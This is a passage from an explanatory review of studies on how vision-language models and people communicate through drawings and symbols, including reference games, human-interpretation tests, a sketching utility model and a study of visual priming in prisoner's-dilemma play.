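| Concept, symbols | 60.3 | 35.7 | 51.4 |
| Story, free drawing | 100.0 | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| Story, symbols | 33.5 | 63.3 | 37.6 |

Overall, 91.2% of games with free drawings succeeded at once, and 97.8% did so eventually. With symbols, 47.8% succeeded at once and 30.7% never did. Gemini did better with symbols on stories than on concepts, while Claude and GPT-5.4 did worse.

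Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the poor results with symbols to a gap between how models produce pictures and how they interpret them. The first game supports this, since Claude sent symbols that had little effect on Claude itself. In the second game, the symbols themselves may be the problem, because one coloured shape can hardly distinguish history from philosophy, whoever sends it. No people played the sender for comparison.

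### How well people understood the pictures

Seven people then answered the same multiple-choice questions. Four saw the models' free drawings, and three saw the pictures made with symbols. For the symbols that most affected the models' code, people's answers matched the direction of the effect about 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mostly associated hearts with iteration. They did better with the symbols that senders had chosen, at about 67%, so the senders seem to have relied on conventions that people share.

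The researchers also compared first attempts that had failed with the final attempts that succeeded.

| Pictures made with symbols | People correct on the first attempt | People correct on the final attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion or iteration | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Concept | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Story | 77.8% | 55.6% |

Free drawings stayed easy to read. People identified the concept from them about 79% to 91% of the time and the story every time.

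The results for symbols all fell, but there were only three participants. The percentages for coding strategies and stories could come from as few as nine answers each, in which case each fall would amount to two answers. A failed first attempt may also have produced a fairly good picture, because nine correct runs out of ten still counted as a failure.

The pattern could also have a simpler explanation. A sender probably tries its most obvious symbol first, so if that fails, almost anything it tries next will be less obvious to people, whether or not it has learned anything about the receiver. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could show people second choices that a sender made without any feedback.

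### How people draw for a partner

People also make drawings that work only in a particular situation. In *Pragmatic Inference and Visual Abstraction Enable Contextual Flexibility During Visual Communication* (Fan, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019), 96 pairs played a reference game with four objects, using drawings instead of words. In "close" rounds, the four objects belonged to one category, such as four dogs. In "far" rounds, they might be a dog, a bird, a car and a chair.

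| | Close | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent drawing | 30.3 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Share of the canvas covered in ink | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Partner chose correctly | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| New viewers chose correctly among all 32 objects | 54.2% | 37.5% |

People spent less than half as long on a drawing when a rough one was enough, and their partners still almost always understood the result. New viewers, who had to choose among all 32 objects, found those quick drawings harder to identify.

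Fan and colleagues explain this with a model of someone who weighs what a drawing tells the viewer against the time it takes. The probability that a viewer picks the target t after seeing sketch s is

V(t) = exp(α · sim(s, t)) / Σₒ exp(α · sim(s, o))

where sim is how strongly the sketch resembles an object, α is how reliably the viewer picks the best match, and the sum runs over the four objects. The value of a sketch is then

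U(s) = wᵢ · [w_d · ln V(t) + (1 − w_d) · sim(s, t)] − w_c · cost(s)

with weights for how much the person cares about informing the viewer, about telling the target from the alternatives, and about saving time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 10 and a quick sketch has a similarity of 0.5 to every dog and 0 to anything else. A viewer picks the right dog 98% of the time when the alternatives are a bird, a car and a chair, but only 25% of the time when they are three other dogs. A careful sketch with a similarity of 0.7 to the target and 0.3 to the other dogs raises that 25% to 95%. When the alternatives are a bird, a car and a chair, more careful drawing could add at most two percentage points, which isn't worth another 15 seconds.

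The full model fitted people's choices better than versions that left out the alternatives or the cost, but it ranked the sketch from the right kind of round higher only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. It also selected from typical human sketches rather than producing its own.

Tartaglini and colleagues report no comparison of this kind. Their senders drew readable pictures, but nobody knows whether a sender would draw "winter" in less detail when the alternatives were "gravity" and "satire" than when they were the other three seasons.

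Human drawings can also come to depend on what two partners have done before. In *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2023) had pairs draw the same chairs repeatedly. The drawings got simpler while accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. New viewers who followed one pair's drawings in sequence improved by 15.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for those who saw a mixture from many pairs. According to *Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact*, groups that drew only among themselves developed abstract shapes that outsiders were less likely to interpret correctly.

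Symbols that outsiders can't read aren't in themselves a sign of an inhuman way of communicating. But in Hawkins and colleagues' study, people's simplified drawings kept the parts that distinguished a chair from the others, and both partners had seen the earlier drawings. In Tartaglini and colleagues' games, the sender remembered its earlier attempts, but each run of the receiver was independent. The sender could therefore learn what worked on the receiver, but the two could not build a shared convention the way partners in the verbal games can.

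Training may affect how well others understand such pictures. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), small sketching agents trained from scratch in larger groups made drawings that agents from other groups understood better. Nobody seems to have tested whether training in larger groups would also make a VLM's symbols clearer to people.

### Influence and meaning

The heart's effect on code is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title that a heart means recursion. If the heart had that meaning for Claude as a word would, one would expect Claude to send it to convey recursion, but Claude mostly sent other symbols. Moving the pictures to the middle of the prompt also removed much of their average effect, whereas a word doesn't normally lose its meaning when it appears later in a message.

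Other effects look more like responses to meaning, because a person could guess the associations from a resemblance or a familiar convention. Horizontal lines made Gemini more likely to search a tree level by level, and vertical lines made it more likely to follow one branch down at a time. Hearts made all three models write more poetically.

A picture can also have an effect that depends little on its content. Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, had six older models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Five models betrayed their partner more often after seeing an aggressive or selfish scene than after a kind one. One of them, Pixtral-12B, betrayed its partner in 147 of 200 rounds after an aggressive or selfish scene, 126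 after a kind one and 74 without a picture, so adding a picture changed its behaviour more than whether the scene was kind.

Ong also tried to reduce the effect. Starting the prompt with "Ignoring the image" clearly helped only GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the difference in behaviour after kind and aggressive scenes in Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, but it also made both models betray their partner more often after either.

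In the heart experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 responded to similar shapes, with a correlation of 0.67 after averaging over colours, but Gemini responded most strongly to different symbols. When Tartaglini and colleagues added three other models and compared all six on the full set of 288 symbols, 13 of the 15 pairs of models had correlations between −0.16 and 0.16. The effects of symbols on one model are therefore of little use for predicting their effects on most others.

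Measures based on labels would miss these effects. A model could name all 288 symbols correctly and agree with people about what each one suggests, yet still write different code when a triangle is present. For researchers who use a codebook, asking a model to explain "presenting" is therefore a limited check on how it will label frames. Stated concepts can still help somewhat, as they did with toxic messages, but a more direct check is to change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a small heart in the corner of the frame, and count how many labels change. Labelling the unchanged frames again would show how many labels change without any edit.
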